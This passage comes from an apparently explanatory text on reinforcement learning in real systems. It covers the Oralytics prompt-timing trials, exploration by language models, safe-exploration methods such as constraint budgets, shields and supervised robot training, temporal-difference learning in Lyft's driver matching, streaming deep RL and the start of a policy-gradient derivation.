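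Funding rules explain much of the remaining design. The US National Institutes of Health requires trials it funds to be registered in advance, including any algorithm that forms part of the treatment. The team therefore fixed the learning rule and the fallbacks for technical failures before the first participant joined, so that nobody would have to improvise changes during the trial. The fixed rule could still update the policy every week.

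Afterwards, the team found evidence that the algorithm had learned to distinguish some situations where a prompt helped from others where it did not. In *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) then reported a timing problem that the algorithm could not fix. The app based its prompt times on the usual brushing times that participants gave at the start, but people often brushed at other times. In 47.6% of the 1,808 half-day periods with both a prompt and a brushing session, the person had already brushed before the prompt.

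A late prompt cannot affect the session that the algorithm credits to it, so late prompts make prompting look less effective than it is. If half of all prompts came too late, a real benefit of 20 seconds would appear as 10 seconds in the data. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many decisions, and the algorithm was already short of data.

### What changed in the second Oralytics trial

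The second trial, still under way, learns when to send a prompt instead of whether to send one. A coin flip now decides each morning and evening whether a participant in the treatment group gets a prompt, which works out at one a day on average. The software predicts each person's next brushing time and schedules the prompt for

μ̂ − ασ̂

where μ̂ is the predicted time, σ̂ is the uncertainty of the prediction and α controls how much margin to leave. This resembles an upper confidence bound turned upside down. UCB1 adds uncertainty to an estimate in order to gather information, while this rule subtracts it to avoid arriving late. The timing model needs no exploration, because the toothbrush records when people brush whatever time the software chose.

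Gullapalli and colleagues report early results for the first 20 participants to finish. In 58.8% of the periods when participants brushed, the time the method scheduled fell within the three hours before brushing, compared with 48.8% for self-reported times. The trial has not yet shown a statistically significant gain for windows of one or two hours. In records from the first trial, the method did worse than self-reported times for a participant with a very irregular routine.

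These figures measure the timing of prompts and do not yet measure whether brushing improves. The full trial is planned to compare 230 adults with and without the digital coaching over 19 weeks, and Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence* lists its completion date as September 2027. The trial's results will show whether the whole package helps, but because of the coin flip, they cannot show whether learning when to withhold a prompt would help more. Gullapalli and colleagues leave learning both decisions together to future work.

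### Language models that explore from context

A language-model agent can read a record of its past actions and rewards, so it might explore sensibly without a separate rule for exploration. *Can large language models explore in-context?* tested this in 2024 by describing bandit problems in words to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it reasoned step by step and received a summary of each action's results instead of the raw history. Many of the other runs ended in what the paper calls suffix failures, where the model never chooses the best action again after some point, as also happens with greedy choice.

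Thomas Schmied and colleagues looked for the cause in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), using Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked a model to calculate upper-confidence scores, which show which action deserves a trial, before choosing an action. Its written calculations were correct 87% of the time. When they were correct, it still took the greedy action in 58% of cases and the optimal one in only 21%. Further training with reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning increased exploration and narrowed the gap between its calculations and its actions.

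The 2026 slot-machine test by Gurjar and colleagues, in which a small model usually abandoned the best arm at ordinary temperatures, supports the same conclusion. All of these models are far weaker than the ones that run agents in late 2026, so their failure rates are not a reliable guide to current systems. But the experiments do show that a model's ability to describe a good exploration rule is poor evidence that it will follow one. An operator has to measure the agent's choices, for example by giving it a bandit problem with known odds and counting how often it abandons the best action.

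When the agent chooses repeatedly from a short list, the operator can also use a separate algorithm to handle exploration. On the help desk, the language model could read the customer's message and write the three candidate replies, while Thompson sampling keeps the counts and picks one. The system would then have a record of how much evidence there is for each kind of reply, and could log the probability of each choice. This would not work directly for an agent that writes a new plan for every task, because no plan recurs often enough to count its successes. The designer would first have to group plans into a few recurring strategies, such as asking a question before acting or acting at once, and explore among those.

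## Keeping exploration within safe limits

An agent that learns by trial can discover that an action is harmful by taking it. Suppose the help-desk team adds a fourth reply, which tells customers to reset the program. It solves 45% of problems, more than any other reply, but for one customer in 200 it also deletes files that have no backup. If the reward records only whether the problem went away, the agent will learn to send everyone this reply. With 1,000 customers a day, about five will lose files every day. Even if the reward includes a large penalty for lost files, the agent still has to cause some losses before it learns to stop sending the reply.

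### Harm that cannot be undone

Once a customer's files are gone, no later action can bring them back. The usual regret guarantees do not cover such irreversible states, because they assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. In a bandit problem, for example, earlier choices do not affect each new customer, and Osband and colleagues' guarantee for posterior sampling assumes that every episode starts afresh.

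Every exploration rule must make some assumption of this kind. For example, a machine might have two unmarked buttons, one that starts it, so that it earns 1 every hour, and one that wrecks it, so that it never earns anything. An agent with no other information has an even chance of pressing the wrong button, whatever rule it follows, so its expected regret grows linearly, reaching T/2 after T hours. To do better, it needs outside information, such as from a manual, a simulator or a person who knows the machine.

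Even where a regret guarantee applies, it can permit a lot of harm. If a reply's average reward is 0.3 below that of the best reply, the proof for UCB1 allows the agent to try it about 820 times in the first 10,000 decisions.

### Limits on average and limits at every step

A designer can give harm its own number instead of mixing it into the reward. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c and a budget d to the ordinary model, and the agent looks for the policy that solves

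maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

For a cooling system, the reward could be the energy saved, and the cost could be the number of minutes the room spends above its temperature limit.

Many algorithms solve this problem with a Lagrange multiplier, λ (lambda), which acts as a price on each unit of cost. The policy learns from r − λc, and after each batch of experience the algorithm adjusts the price:

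λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

C is the average cost in the latest batch, and η (eta) is a step size. Suppose the budget is 2 minutes a day, λ is 0.5 and η is 0.05. If the room averages 6 minutes a day above the limit, λ rises to 0.7 and the policy becomes more careful. If the next average is 1 minute, λ falls to 0.65. The designer doesn't have to guess the right value of λ, but λ rises only after violations, so an agent can far exceed its budget early in learning.

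Constrained policy optimisation is meant to keep the agent within safe limits by restricting each update. The new policy must stay close to the old one, and its predicted constraint violations must stay below a set threshold. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025), in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control of Nonlinear Systems*, tested the method on simulated running robots with a speed limit and still found minor violations. Another agent, whose reward left out the speed limit, ran as fast as it could.

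A cost budget also limits only the average cost. If the cooling agent keeps the room below its limit for 99 days and lets it overheat for 200 minutes on the hundredth, the average without discounting is 2 minutes a day. The agent has met its budget, even though the overheating may have destroyed the servers. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* calls a limit on the average a soft constraint, as opposed to a hard constraint, which the agent must never violate.

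*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes a way to turn a budget into a limit at every step. In its simplest form, the method divides the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps. With a budget of 12 minutes for the day, each hour gets half a minute. If the first two hours use 6 minutes, each of the other 22 gets about 0.27. The total stays within 12 minutes as long as the agent correctly predicts how much of the budget each action will use and always has at least one action within the limit. The full method also tightens the limit when it forecasts riskier conditions. In a simulated motorway-merging task, it led to fewer violations than fixed limits did.

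### Blocking an action before it runs

A shield is software that checks each action the policy selects and replaces any that its rules forbid. On the help desk, the operator can simply remove the reset from the list of replies, so no policy update can bring it back. A learned limit is less secure because later updates can erase it.

Removing an action works when it is always unacceptable. If the danger depends on the state, the shield needs a model that predicts the action's consequences beyond the next moment. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. Once it is closer than that to a wall, braking can no longer prevent a crash, even though the car may not reach the wall for another second, so the shield has to brake before then.

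Shielding also affects what the agent learns. If the policy proposes accelerating and the shield brakes instead, the log has to contain both actions, or the agent will credit accelerating with the results of braking.

### Limiting losses without a list of dangers

An operator who already has a decent policy can require that learning never costs more than a set share of its performance. If the trusted policy, or baseline, earns r₀ per decision on average and the permitted loss is a share α, the agent's expected total after every n decisions must satisfy

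Σ rₜ ≥ (1 − α) n r₀

Suppose the baseline sends everyone instructions, which solve 30% of problems, and α is 5%. The agent must then solve at least 0.285 problems per customer on average. Each customer who gets instructions adds 0.015 to the agent's reserve, while each trial of a new reply might use up 0.285. The agent can therefore try the new reply once for every 19 customers who get instructions. Once it has good evidence that the new reply solves at least 20% of problems, a trial uses up at most 0.085, so the agent can try it once for about every six customers who get instructions.

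This guarantee assumes that the operator knows how well the baseline performs and that the worst a trial can do is leave a problem unsolved. It would not protect customers from the reset, because the total does not include deleted files. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) therefore pairs a trusted policy with separate limits that must hold at all times in every episode. One of its examples is data-centre cooling, where rule-based controllers have kept temperatures in range for years and the danger is greatest when a new agent starts exploring.

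The agent can also avoid actions whose effects it cannot predict well. It does this by adding uncertainty to the estimated harm, much as an upper-confidence rule adds it to the estimated reward. Suppose a water temperature must not exceed 45°F, and the agent predicts 44°F for two settings, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5 degrees. Adding one standard deviation gives 44.5°F and 45.5°F, so the agent may use only the first setting. This protects against prediction errors only when the estimated uncertainty is large enough to cover them.

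Even if nobody knows what might go wrong, the operator can limit how many people it affects. Sending the reset to 1% of customers would mean ten trials a day, so one person would lose files about every 20 days instead of five people every day. But the team would discover the fault more slowly. There is a 22% chance that the first 300 trials, a month's worth, would delete nobody's files, and the team might then offer the reset to everyone.

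### Cooling buildings and data centres

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial that combined several of these methods. A team from DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane let an agent control the chiller plants, which supply cold water for air conditioning, at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the agent read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. Its reward was higher when the plant used less energy.

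The agent had to obey 59 limits on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings. It could guarantee the action limits by checking them before acting. For the sensor limits, it relied on forecasts from ten neural networks and treated disagreement among them as uncertainty. At each decision, the agent generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings and discarded any that would break a sensor limit under a pessimistic forecast. It usually chose the remaining combination with the best energy forecast after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions, about 14 a day, it instead favoured promising combinations whose energy use was uncertain. It retrained daily on the new data.

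The plant's ordinary rule-based controller remained the default. The agent took over only when an operator flipped a switch, and control returned automatically to the rule-based controller if the agent broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or could not find a permitted action. Staff could also switch the agent off at any time.

The agent and the ordinary controller alternated days for three months at each site, so the agent ran each plant for at most about 1,100 hours. After adjusting for weather and demand, Luo and colleagues found that the agent used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Even with the pessimistic forecasts, it met the sensor limits most of the time but not always, about as often as the ordinary controller did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the work as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

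The trials also showed that an agent that never explores may not learn how its settings affect energy use. The ordinary controller had produced about ten times as much data as the agent, but it nearly always chose the same settings. When networks were trained on this data, their predictions of energy use often did not depend on the settings at all. Luo and colleagues eventually trained only on the agent's data.

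Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoided live exploration by training a policy on 15 to 20 months of records from two server rooms in a commercial data centre in China. They used a model that includes some of the physics of heat flow. The data centre's operator let the policy control four air-cooling units in each room, then six, and finally all ten or eleven. Over more than 2,000 hours, the policy caused no temperature violations. The energy used for cooling, relative to the energy used by the servers, was 14% to 21% lower than under conventional control.

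Zhan and colleagues put the temperature limit into the reward as a smooth penalty. Before weighting, the penalty is about 0.05 at three degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 3.05 at three degrees above it. This penalty discourages high temperatures without forbidding them, so the clean record does not guarantee that the policy will stay within the limit. On a test rig with 22 servers, two other learning methods used less energy but broke the temperature limit. The 2,000 hours in the data centre are also little evidence about agents that explore, because this policy never explored there.

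### Robots that learn under human supervision

Dangerous movements of a robot arm are harder to list in full than forbidden settings of a chiller, so researchers often rely on a person to step in. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence trained two-armed robots this way. The robot attempts a task, and a person records whether it succeeded. In some attempts, an expert takes over by remote control to correct a mistake. A value network then learns to predict how many steps remain until success, and the system uses these predictions to label each action's advantage as positive or negative. The policy trains on all the records, with this label as an extra input. When the robot works, the system sets the label to positive so that the robot produces the kind of action that went better than expected.

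Two rounds of 300 attempts, without human corrections, raised the number of T-shirts and shorts the robots folded per hour by 50%. Assembling cardboard boxes took more practice, with 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with expert corrections in each round. Each round would take 160 hours of robot time if every attempt lasted the full ten minutes allowed. After two rounds, the robots assembled twice as many boxes per hour and succeeded about 90% of the time at both folding and labelling the box. A robot trained with the same method made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

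The robots explored little, mostly taking the actions with the highest ratings under the current policy. Variety in their actions came from the policy's randomness and the experts' corrections. The policy changed only between rounds. The results therefore support supervised practice with occasional updates, but they do not show that a robot can safely experiment alone.

Amin and colleagues' training method labels every human correction as a good action, although they acknowledge that experts are inconsistent. *Q-OIL* (2026) examined this problem with eight people supervising simulated robots. They tended to step in when the robot's progress stalled, and their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. Taking over can even create a hazard, since a mismatch between the person's controls and the robot's position caused abrupt movements in earlier work cited by *ROVE*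 (2026).

Supervision also takes a lot of labour. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, trained a robot arm on five tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel. With HIL-SERL, an established method, people controlled the arm for 34.3% of the training steps. Deng and colleagues added a network that estimates how close the robot is to success. If the estimate stops rising for a while, the network takes over and steers the arm towards a state that previously led out of a similar difficulty. Human control fell to 14.6% of steps, and the success rate after training rose from 81% to 88%. That is seven more successes in 100 test attempts, which could be chance. An alternative that predicted failures instead of tracking progress reduced human control to 24.6%, with a success rate of 77%.

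The network responds to lack of progress, and Deng and colleagues explain that most human effort goes into attempts that are safe but making no progress. The fall in human control therefore does not mean that danger fell by the same amount. Deng and colleagues still want people to supervise for rare, unsafe failures. A follow-up, *UniIntervene++* (2026), keeps a human override as a separate safety layer.

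A supervisor who rarely has to intervene may also react more slowly. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) lists fatigue and delay among the reasons human supervision limits how long robots can train. If a supervisor takes half a second to react, an arm moving at half a metre per second travels 25 centimetres in that time, so the robot also needs automatic limits on speed and force.

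A robot that explores within safe limits may not need constant correction. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) recommends that a person complete the first three to five attempts and then let the robot explore within safety boundaries. After five failures in a row, the person demonstrates the whole task again. Letting the robot explore often worked better than frequent guidance in states where the right action was very uncertain.

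### Hazards that the limits miss

People can write limits only for hazards they have thought of. Luo and colleagues found that building managers could easily recognise unacceptable situations but struggled to list them all in advance. Some of the limits they wrote conflicted, leaving the agent with no permitted action. Others barred the agent from actions that the ordinary controller took. The team could find these mistakes because the agent stopped or passed up a better setting. A missing limit has no such visible effect, so people may discover it only after damage occurs.

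A shield can also fail when its limit is right but its model of the car is wrong. If rain reduces the car's braking from 8 to 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres to stop instead of 25. A shield still set for a dry road brakes 25 metres from the wall, and the car hits it at about 12 metres per second. Tomashevskiy's method would adjust the limit to the weather, but only if it detected or predicted the change correctly. The designer could instead assume a wet road all year, but the car would then brake earlier than necessary on most days.

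Faulty sensors can hide a violation. At one of Luo and colleagues' sites, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor in the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main supply to exactly 45°F. This saved energy and was harmless as long as the main sensor was accurate. If the main sensor had instead been reading 2°F too low, the water would have been too warm even though every recorded reading was within limits. Engineers would have needed a separate thermometer to find the error.

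## Updating value estimates after each outcome

When one decision affects the next, the full result of an action can take hours to appear. For example, where a driver's 7 am trip ends can affect the driver's earnings until the evening. Temporal-difference learning lets an agent correct its value estimates after every step instead of waiting for the final result.

### Correcting a forecast with a later forecast

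Suppose the help-desk assistant holds longer conversations and keeps estimating its chance of solving the customer's problem. Its first estimate is 40%. The customer then answers a question, and the answer points to a fault that the assistant fixes 80% of the time, so the estimate rises to 80%. The second estimate uses more information, so the first now looks too low, and the assistant can raise its estimate for similar openings before the conversation ends.

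The return from any state is the next reward plus the discounted return from the state that follows. The correct value of a state is therefore the average of r + γV(s′), where s′ is the next state. The agent doesn't know this average, but every step gives it one sample, and it moves its estimate part of the way towards that sample:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here α (alpha) is the step size, and the amount in brackets is the temporal-difference error. In the example, the reward so far is 0, so without discounting the error is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. A step size of 0.1 raises the first estimate from 40% to 44%.

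The agent can instead wait until the conversation ends and move the estimate towards the actual result, 1 or 0. This delays the update and can ignore what the agent has learned from other conversations. Suppose a rare error message has appeared in only one conversation, which then led to a common situation. The assistant has solved 75 of 100 problems in that situation, but this time it failed. Averaging the actual results gives the message a value of 0. The temporal-difference update moves its value towards 0.75, which is probably a better estimate.

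Bootstrapping, which means correcting one estimate with another, also carries errors from one state to the next. If customers with the rare message are harder to help, but the description of the common situation leaves out the message, the agent will keep overestimating their chances. More data will not fix this unless the designer adds the message to the state.

### SARSA and Q-learning

To choose between actions, an agent needs a value for each action, Q(s,a). Two standard rules learn these values. They differ only in how they estimate what the next state is worth:

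SARSA: Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Q-learning: Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a)]

SARSA is named after the five items in its update: state, action, reward, next state and next action. It uses the action a′ that the agent takes next, even if that action is exploratory. Q-learning instead uses the highest-valued action b in the next state, whichever action the agent takes. SARSA therefore learns how well the agent does while it explores, whereas Q-learning learns how well it would do if it stopped exploring.

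The difference matters when exploration can lead to large penalties. Suppose a cleaning robot can cross a landing in 10 steps along the top of a staircase, or in 14 steps on a route further from the edge. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and ends the trip. The robot moves in a random direction 10% of the time, and one of its four directions leads over the edge, so each step beside the stairs carries a 2.5% risk of a fall. Over 10 steps, the risk is about 22%.

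Q-learning values each route as if the robot never moved at random and so never fell, which gives −10 for the short route and −14 for the long one. The robot therefore takes the short route and keeps falling down the stairs. SARSA includes the falls and values the short route at about −31, so the robot takes the long one. These figures ignore the few steps wasted by other random moves. SARSA would switch to the short route only if the robot moved at random less than about 1.7% of the time.

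SARSA suits an agent that keeps exploring throughout operation, while Q-learning suits one that explores during training and then acts greedily. In the cliff-walking task, an agent using either rule can safely take the short route along the edge if a shield blocks every step over it. Without a shield, a SARSA agent still has to fall a few times before it learns to stay away from the edge.

Q-learning can learn from records produced by other policies, as long as they include enough trials of every action, while SARSA needs records from the policy it is evaluating. Expected SARSA, a variant, replaces the value of the single next action with the average value of all possible actions, weighted by their probabilities under the policy. This removes the noise that the random choice of the next action adds to each update.

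### How Lyft puts a value on a driver's position

Lyft's matching algorithm applies the temporal-difference update to a whole city. Azagirre and colleagues built the decision process around the individual driver because, they explain, treating the matching system as a single agent would have given it far too many possible actions. All drivers follow the same model. A driver's state consists of location, time, and nearby supply and demand. The driver either serves a request, for which the reward is the fare, or waits, for which the reward is zero.

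The value of a state is what an average driver there can expect to earn over the following hours. If two drivers start in Oakland at 7 am, and one goes on to earn 300 dollars and the other 150, the value of being in Oakland at 7 am is 225 dollars.

Lyft uses these values to calculate the advantage of each possible trip:

r + (1 − p)(γᵈV(s′) − V(s))

Here r is the expected fare, p is the chance that the trip is cancelled, d is its duration, and s′ is the driver's state at the destination. A longer trip discounts the destination's value more because the driver arrives later. If the fare is 45 dollars, the discounted value of the destination is 190, and the trip can't be cancelled, the advantage for the Oakland driver is 45 + 190 − 225 = 10 dollars. With a 20% chance of cancellation, the expected fare is 36 dollars and the advantage is 8.

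The advantage becomes the weight w of the match in the assignment problem that Lyft solves every few seconds. Subtracting V(s) accounts for what the driver could have earned otherwise. If a second driver could reach the same rider equally fast from a quiet area where the value is only 180 dollars, that match would have an advantage of 55. This higher weight would favor sending the second driver and keeping the first in Oakland for the next request.

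After each round of matching, Lyft updates its values:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γᵈV(s′) − V(s)]

For the 45-dollar trip, the target is 45 + 190 = 235 dollars and the temporal-difference error is 10. With a step size of 0.1, the Oakland value rises from 225 to 226. The update needs only the fare, the duration and the current value of the destination, so Lyft can learn from the match before the driver goes home.

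Lyft also updates its value estimates when a driver gets no match. It treats the wait as a four-second trip with no fare, which slightly lowers the value of the driver's location. If the discount over four seconds is 0.9995, one idle driver lowers a value of $225 by about one cent per round. If 20 drivers wait in the same place for ten minutes without a match, their 3,000 updates lower the value to about $194. A surplus of drivers therefore makes the area less attractive in later matches, without anyone having to forecast the surplus.

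Azagirre and colleagues compared driver values in Miami during the week of New Year's Eve with those of the week before. The values began at similar levels in both weeks. On New Year's Eve, demand rose, drivers became scarce, and the values climbed above the previous week's. They stayed higher for several days, then returned to the previous week's levels during the last two days of the week. The update rule accounts for this pattern because drivers get more fares and spend fewer rounds idle during a shortage.

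Azagirre and colleagues conclude that the algorithm reacted correctly. The values moved in the right direction, but the published curves use a normalised scale and don't show drivers' later earnings, so readers can't tell from them whether the values rose by the right amount or quickly enough.

Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes a similar approach, in which the matching algorithm uses a learned driver value. However, Uber improves its value function by retraining it periodically. Such a system can anticipate New Year's Eve if its records include earlier ones. But it can't respond to an unexpected shortage until the next training run unless its state includes current supply and demand.

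### Why Lyft chose a sum over a neural network

A separate value for every combination of place, time and vehicle would leave many states with almost no data. Lyft shares data between states by building each value from a weighted sum:

V(s) ≈ Σ wₛ(k)v(k)

Each k is a factor such as a square on the map, a period of the day, a type of vehicle or a combination of these. The algorithm learns the factor values v(k), while engineers fix the weights wₛ(k) in advance. A map square's weight is larger when the driver is closer to its centre.

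For example, suppose a driver is near the boundary between two squares worth $240 and $202.50. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the driver's value is 0.6 × $240 + 0.4 × $202.50 = $225. If this value looks wrong, an engineer can look up both numbers and see which trips changed them. In a neural network, thousands of parameters could contribute to the same estimate, and a trip elsewhere in the city could change it.

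Azagirre and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks are well suited to such a complex problem, but judged them "not transparent enough" for real-time use in a critical system. Transparency was useful because real matching is more complicated than the formulas. A driver can receive a new match before dropping off the current rider, switch from one rider to another, or qualify for several types of ride. An early version of the algorithm missed some of these complications and recommended poor matches in a significant number of cases.

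The simpler design requires engineers to choose the factors themselves. If one map square covers both banks of a river, drivers on either side share its value even if only one side has passengers. A neural network might learn the difference from the drivers' coordinates, but Lyft's algorithm can learn it only if another factor separates the two banks.

### The step size as memory

A constant step size α multiplies the weight of old outcomes by 1 − α at every update. The weight of an outcome halves in about 7 updates when α is 0.1, and in about 69 when α is 0.01. How long this takes depends on how often updates happen. With α at 0.1, the weight might halve in ten minutes for a common software fault that brings the help desk seven customers in that time, but take a month for a rare fault.

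If the environment doesn't change, old outcomes are as informative as new ones, so the step size should shrink. Setting it to 1/n at the nth update gives the ordinary average of all outcomes. The standard proofs that estimates converge to the correct value require two conditions. The step sizes must add up to infinity, so that the agent can overcome any bad starting estimate, and their squares must add up to a finite number, so that the effect of noise eventually disappears. The sequence 1/n meets both conditions, but a constant step size fails the second.

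A constant step size works better than an ordinary average when the environment changes, because the average reacts too slowly, as it did after the help-desk redesign. Lyft's problem keeps changing even without holidays or storms, and Behdin and colleagues identify the system's own matches as the main cause. Temporal-difference learning adds another source of change, because each update uses an estimate of the next state's value that is still improving. A step size that shrinks too fast can therefore leave early errors in the estimates for a long time.

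The best constant step size balances noise against delay. Suppose the targets for one area scatter around its true value with a standard deviation of 60 dollars, while the true value rises by 50 cents per update. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate's random error has a standard deviation of about 14 dollars, and the estimate trails the true value by about 5 dollars. With a step size of 0.01, the random error falls to about 4 dollars, but the lag grows to 50 dollars. A step size of roughly 0.065 gives the lowest overall error, about 13 dollars. This calculation assumes the targets are independent of the estimate, which is only approximately true when the agent bootstraps.

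An operator can detect a badly chosen step size in the logs:

- If it is too large, the estimate jumps after every unusual outcome, and actions with similar values keep changing places. Positive errors tend to be followed by negative ones, because each update overreacts to noise.
- If it is too small, the errors keep the same sign for long periods. Had Lyft's step size been too small for New Year's Eve, its errors in Miami would have stayed positive for hours while the values slowly caught up.

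The agent judges each value estimate against its own later estimates, so the errors can average zero even when the values are wrong. To check the values, Lyft would have to compare them with what drivers went on to earn.

### How estimates can grow without limit

Value estimates can diverge when an agent combines bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data, although each is useful separately. Function approximation means calculating values from shared parameters, as Lyft's sum and neural networks do.

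Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and estimates the value of a suburb as w and the value of an airport as 2w. No driver earns anything in either place, so both values should be zero, but w starts at 10. The log contains only trips from the suburb to the airport. With a discount of 0.9, the temporal-difference error for the first trip is 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8. A step size of 0.1 raises w to 10.8. This raises the airport's estimated value to 21.6, so the next error is larger. Each update increases w by 8%, and after 100 updates w is about 22,000.

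Removing any of the three techniques stops the growth. If each place had its own table entry, the suburb's value would rise to 18 and stay there, because changing it would no longer change the airport's. If the agent waited for actual earnings instead of bootstrapping, those earnings would be zero and the updates would reduce w. On-policy data would include records of what happened after drivers reached the airport. If they earned nothing and went home, each of those records would cut w by 40%, more than cancelling the 8% increase.

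Lyft uses the first two techniques but learns on-policy, from the matches its current values produce. Q-learning with a neural network uses all three. It can diverge, so designers usually add safeguards. DQN, the best-known version, stores past experience and trains on random samples from it. It also takes the value of the next state from an older copy of the network, so updating the network doesn't immediately change its training target.

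### Learning from a single stream

These safeguards require memory, and stored experience can become outdated when the world changes. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* tests DQN and two other standard methods, PPO and SAC, without stored experience, so that they learn from each experience only once, as it arrives. Across 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks, their median performance was close to that of a random policy, even with the best of 30 settings for each task. Performance recovered when the methods could store enough experience again.

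The same paper presents Stream-X, a set of changes that makes learning work without storing past experience. First, it rescales inputs and rewards using running statistics, so that a sudden change of scale doesn't disrupt learning. Second, it keeps the signals inside the network within a similar range and starts most connections at zero, which reduces interference between situations. Third, it divides each parameter's proposed change by a slowly fading record of the largest recent change, so no parameter can move by more than the step size, however extreme the outcome. However, one outlier also shrinks later updates until the record fades.

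Stream-X also uses an eligibility trace, which applies part of each error correction to earlier states. The basic temporal-difference update corrects only the latest state, so an agent may have to reach a distant reward many times before the reward affects the value estimates for the decisions that led to it. If the trace fades by a factor of 0.8 per step, a state five steps back gets about a third of the correction. Stream-Q, the Q-learning version, clears the trace after an exploratory action so that the results of that action don't affect the values of the greedy actions before it.

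With one group of settings per algorithm, Stream-X often matched methods that store experience. A further test of how it handles change used a simulated four-legged robot on a floor that switched between high grip and almost none every two million steps. Over 60 runs, the Stream-X agent recovered after each switch and, on average, did at least as well each time a surface returned as it had the time before. SAC, which stored a million experiences, collapsed after the first switch and never properly recovered. PPO didn't collapse, but it didn't show the same improvement as Stream-X.

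Outdated records probably explain SAC's initial collapse, since most of its store described the old floor, but they can't fully explain why it kept performing poorly after new records had replaced them. The paper mentions plasticity loss, a decline in a network's ability to learn, as a possible cause of PPO's weaker results. It also doesn't establish how much of the Stream-X agent's advantage came from having no store rather than from its other changes.

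Stream-X can run on very small devices. Stream-Q learned the video game Pong from screen images on a microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory, raising its share of wins from about 45% to 97% over 500,000 steps. Storing a million of those images would have taken about a gigabyte. In another demonstration, a real four-legged robot learned to face a given direction in a laboratory where people moved around and daylight faded. It was still consistently off target after six hours but nearly accurate after ten.

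*An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* notes that researchers moved to stored experience partly because it makes more efficient use of data that is hard to collect. The simulated control tasks took five million steps each, while the first Oralytics trial produced 11,060 decisions in total. An agent with so little data has good reason to keep it, even if its memory could support only streaming. The case for streaming is stronger when experience is plentiful and quickly goes out of date, or when privacy rules forbid storing it.

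The size of each update remains difficult to control because the step size limits the change in the parameters rather than the change in the value. In the map example, the standard linear update multiplies each square's change by its weight. With an error of 10 dollars and a step size of 0.1, the squares weighted 0.6 and 0.4 rise by 60 and 40 cents, but the driver's value rises by 52 cents instead of a dollar.

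*Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* starts from the desired change in the value. The designer chooses a fraction η (eta) of the error to remove, and the algorithm calculates the step size needed:

α = η / ‖∇V(s)‖²

The denominator measures how strongly the value responds to its parameters. In the map example it is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so removing a tenth of the error requires a step size of about 0.19, which raises the driver's value by exactly one dollar. The formula is only approximate for a neural network, which is not linear. In tests on three simulated robots, the actual change in value was between about 88% and 107% of the intended change in all but the most extreme 2% of updates.

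The method never reduces η over time because it is designed to track a changing target. On many tasks, it did about as well as methods with stored experience, and it was less sensitive to the scale of the reward than the original Stream-X. Without reward scaling, it scored 5,423 on the four-legged robot, compared with 558 for the earlier method. With scaling, the scores were 5,513 and 4,898.

Both methods control how much an update changes the value of the current state, but a neural network's value estimates for different states share parameters. If the current value responds weakly to the parameters, the formula gives a large step, which can cause large, unintended changes in the values of other states. The researchers tried a safeguard against this, but it didn't improve their results. An operator can check for these side effects by recording how the values of a fixed set of test states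 change after each group of updates.

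## Updating the policy itself from live use

Lyft's algorithm learns the value of each driver's position and uses those values to choose matches. A language model can't easily work this way, because it would have to compare the values of an enormous number of possible replies. Policy-gradient methods avoid this comparison by adjusting the probabilities of actions directly. Cursor uses this approach for Tab and trains Composer in a similar loop.

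### The gradient for one decision

Suppose Tab has a suggestion that the programmer would accept 40% of the time, and it currently shows such suggestions 60% of the time. At the 25% threshold used earlier, showing the suggestion earns 0.15 on average and showing nothing earns 0. The model's preference for showing is a number θ (theta), which determines the probability of showing:

π = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

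At 60%, θ is about 0.41. The average reward per request is J = 0.15π. A small increase in θ raises π by π(1 − π) times as much, so the gradient, the rate at which the average reward changes with θ, is

dJ/dθ = π(1 − π) × 0.15 = 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.036

The gradient is positive, so the update raises θ. With a step size of 1, the probability of showing rises from 60% to 60.9%. If the chance of acceptance were 10%, the expected reward would be −0.15 and the update would lower θ by the same amount.

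Tab can't do this calculation directly because it doesn't know the chance of acceptance. The policy gradient theorem makes it possible to estimate the gradient from outcomes alone. For a single decision, the theorem follows from a rule of calculus: the change in a probability equals the probability times the change in its logarithm. Therefore

dJ/dθ = Σ π(a) r(a) d log π(a)/dθ = E[r × d log π(a)/dθ]

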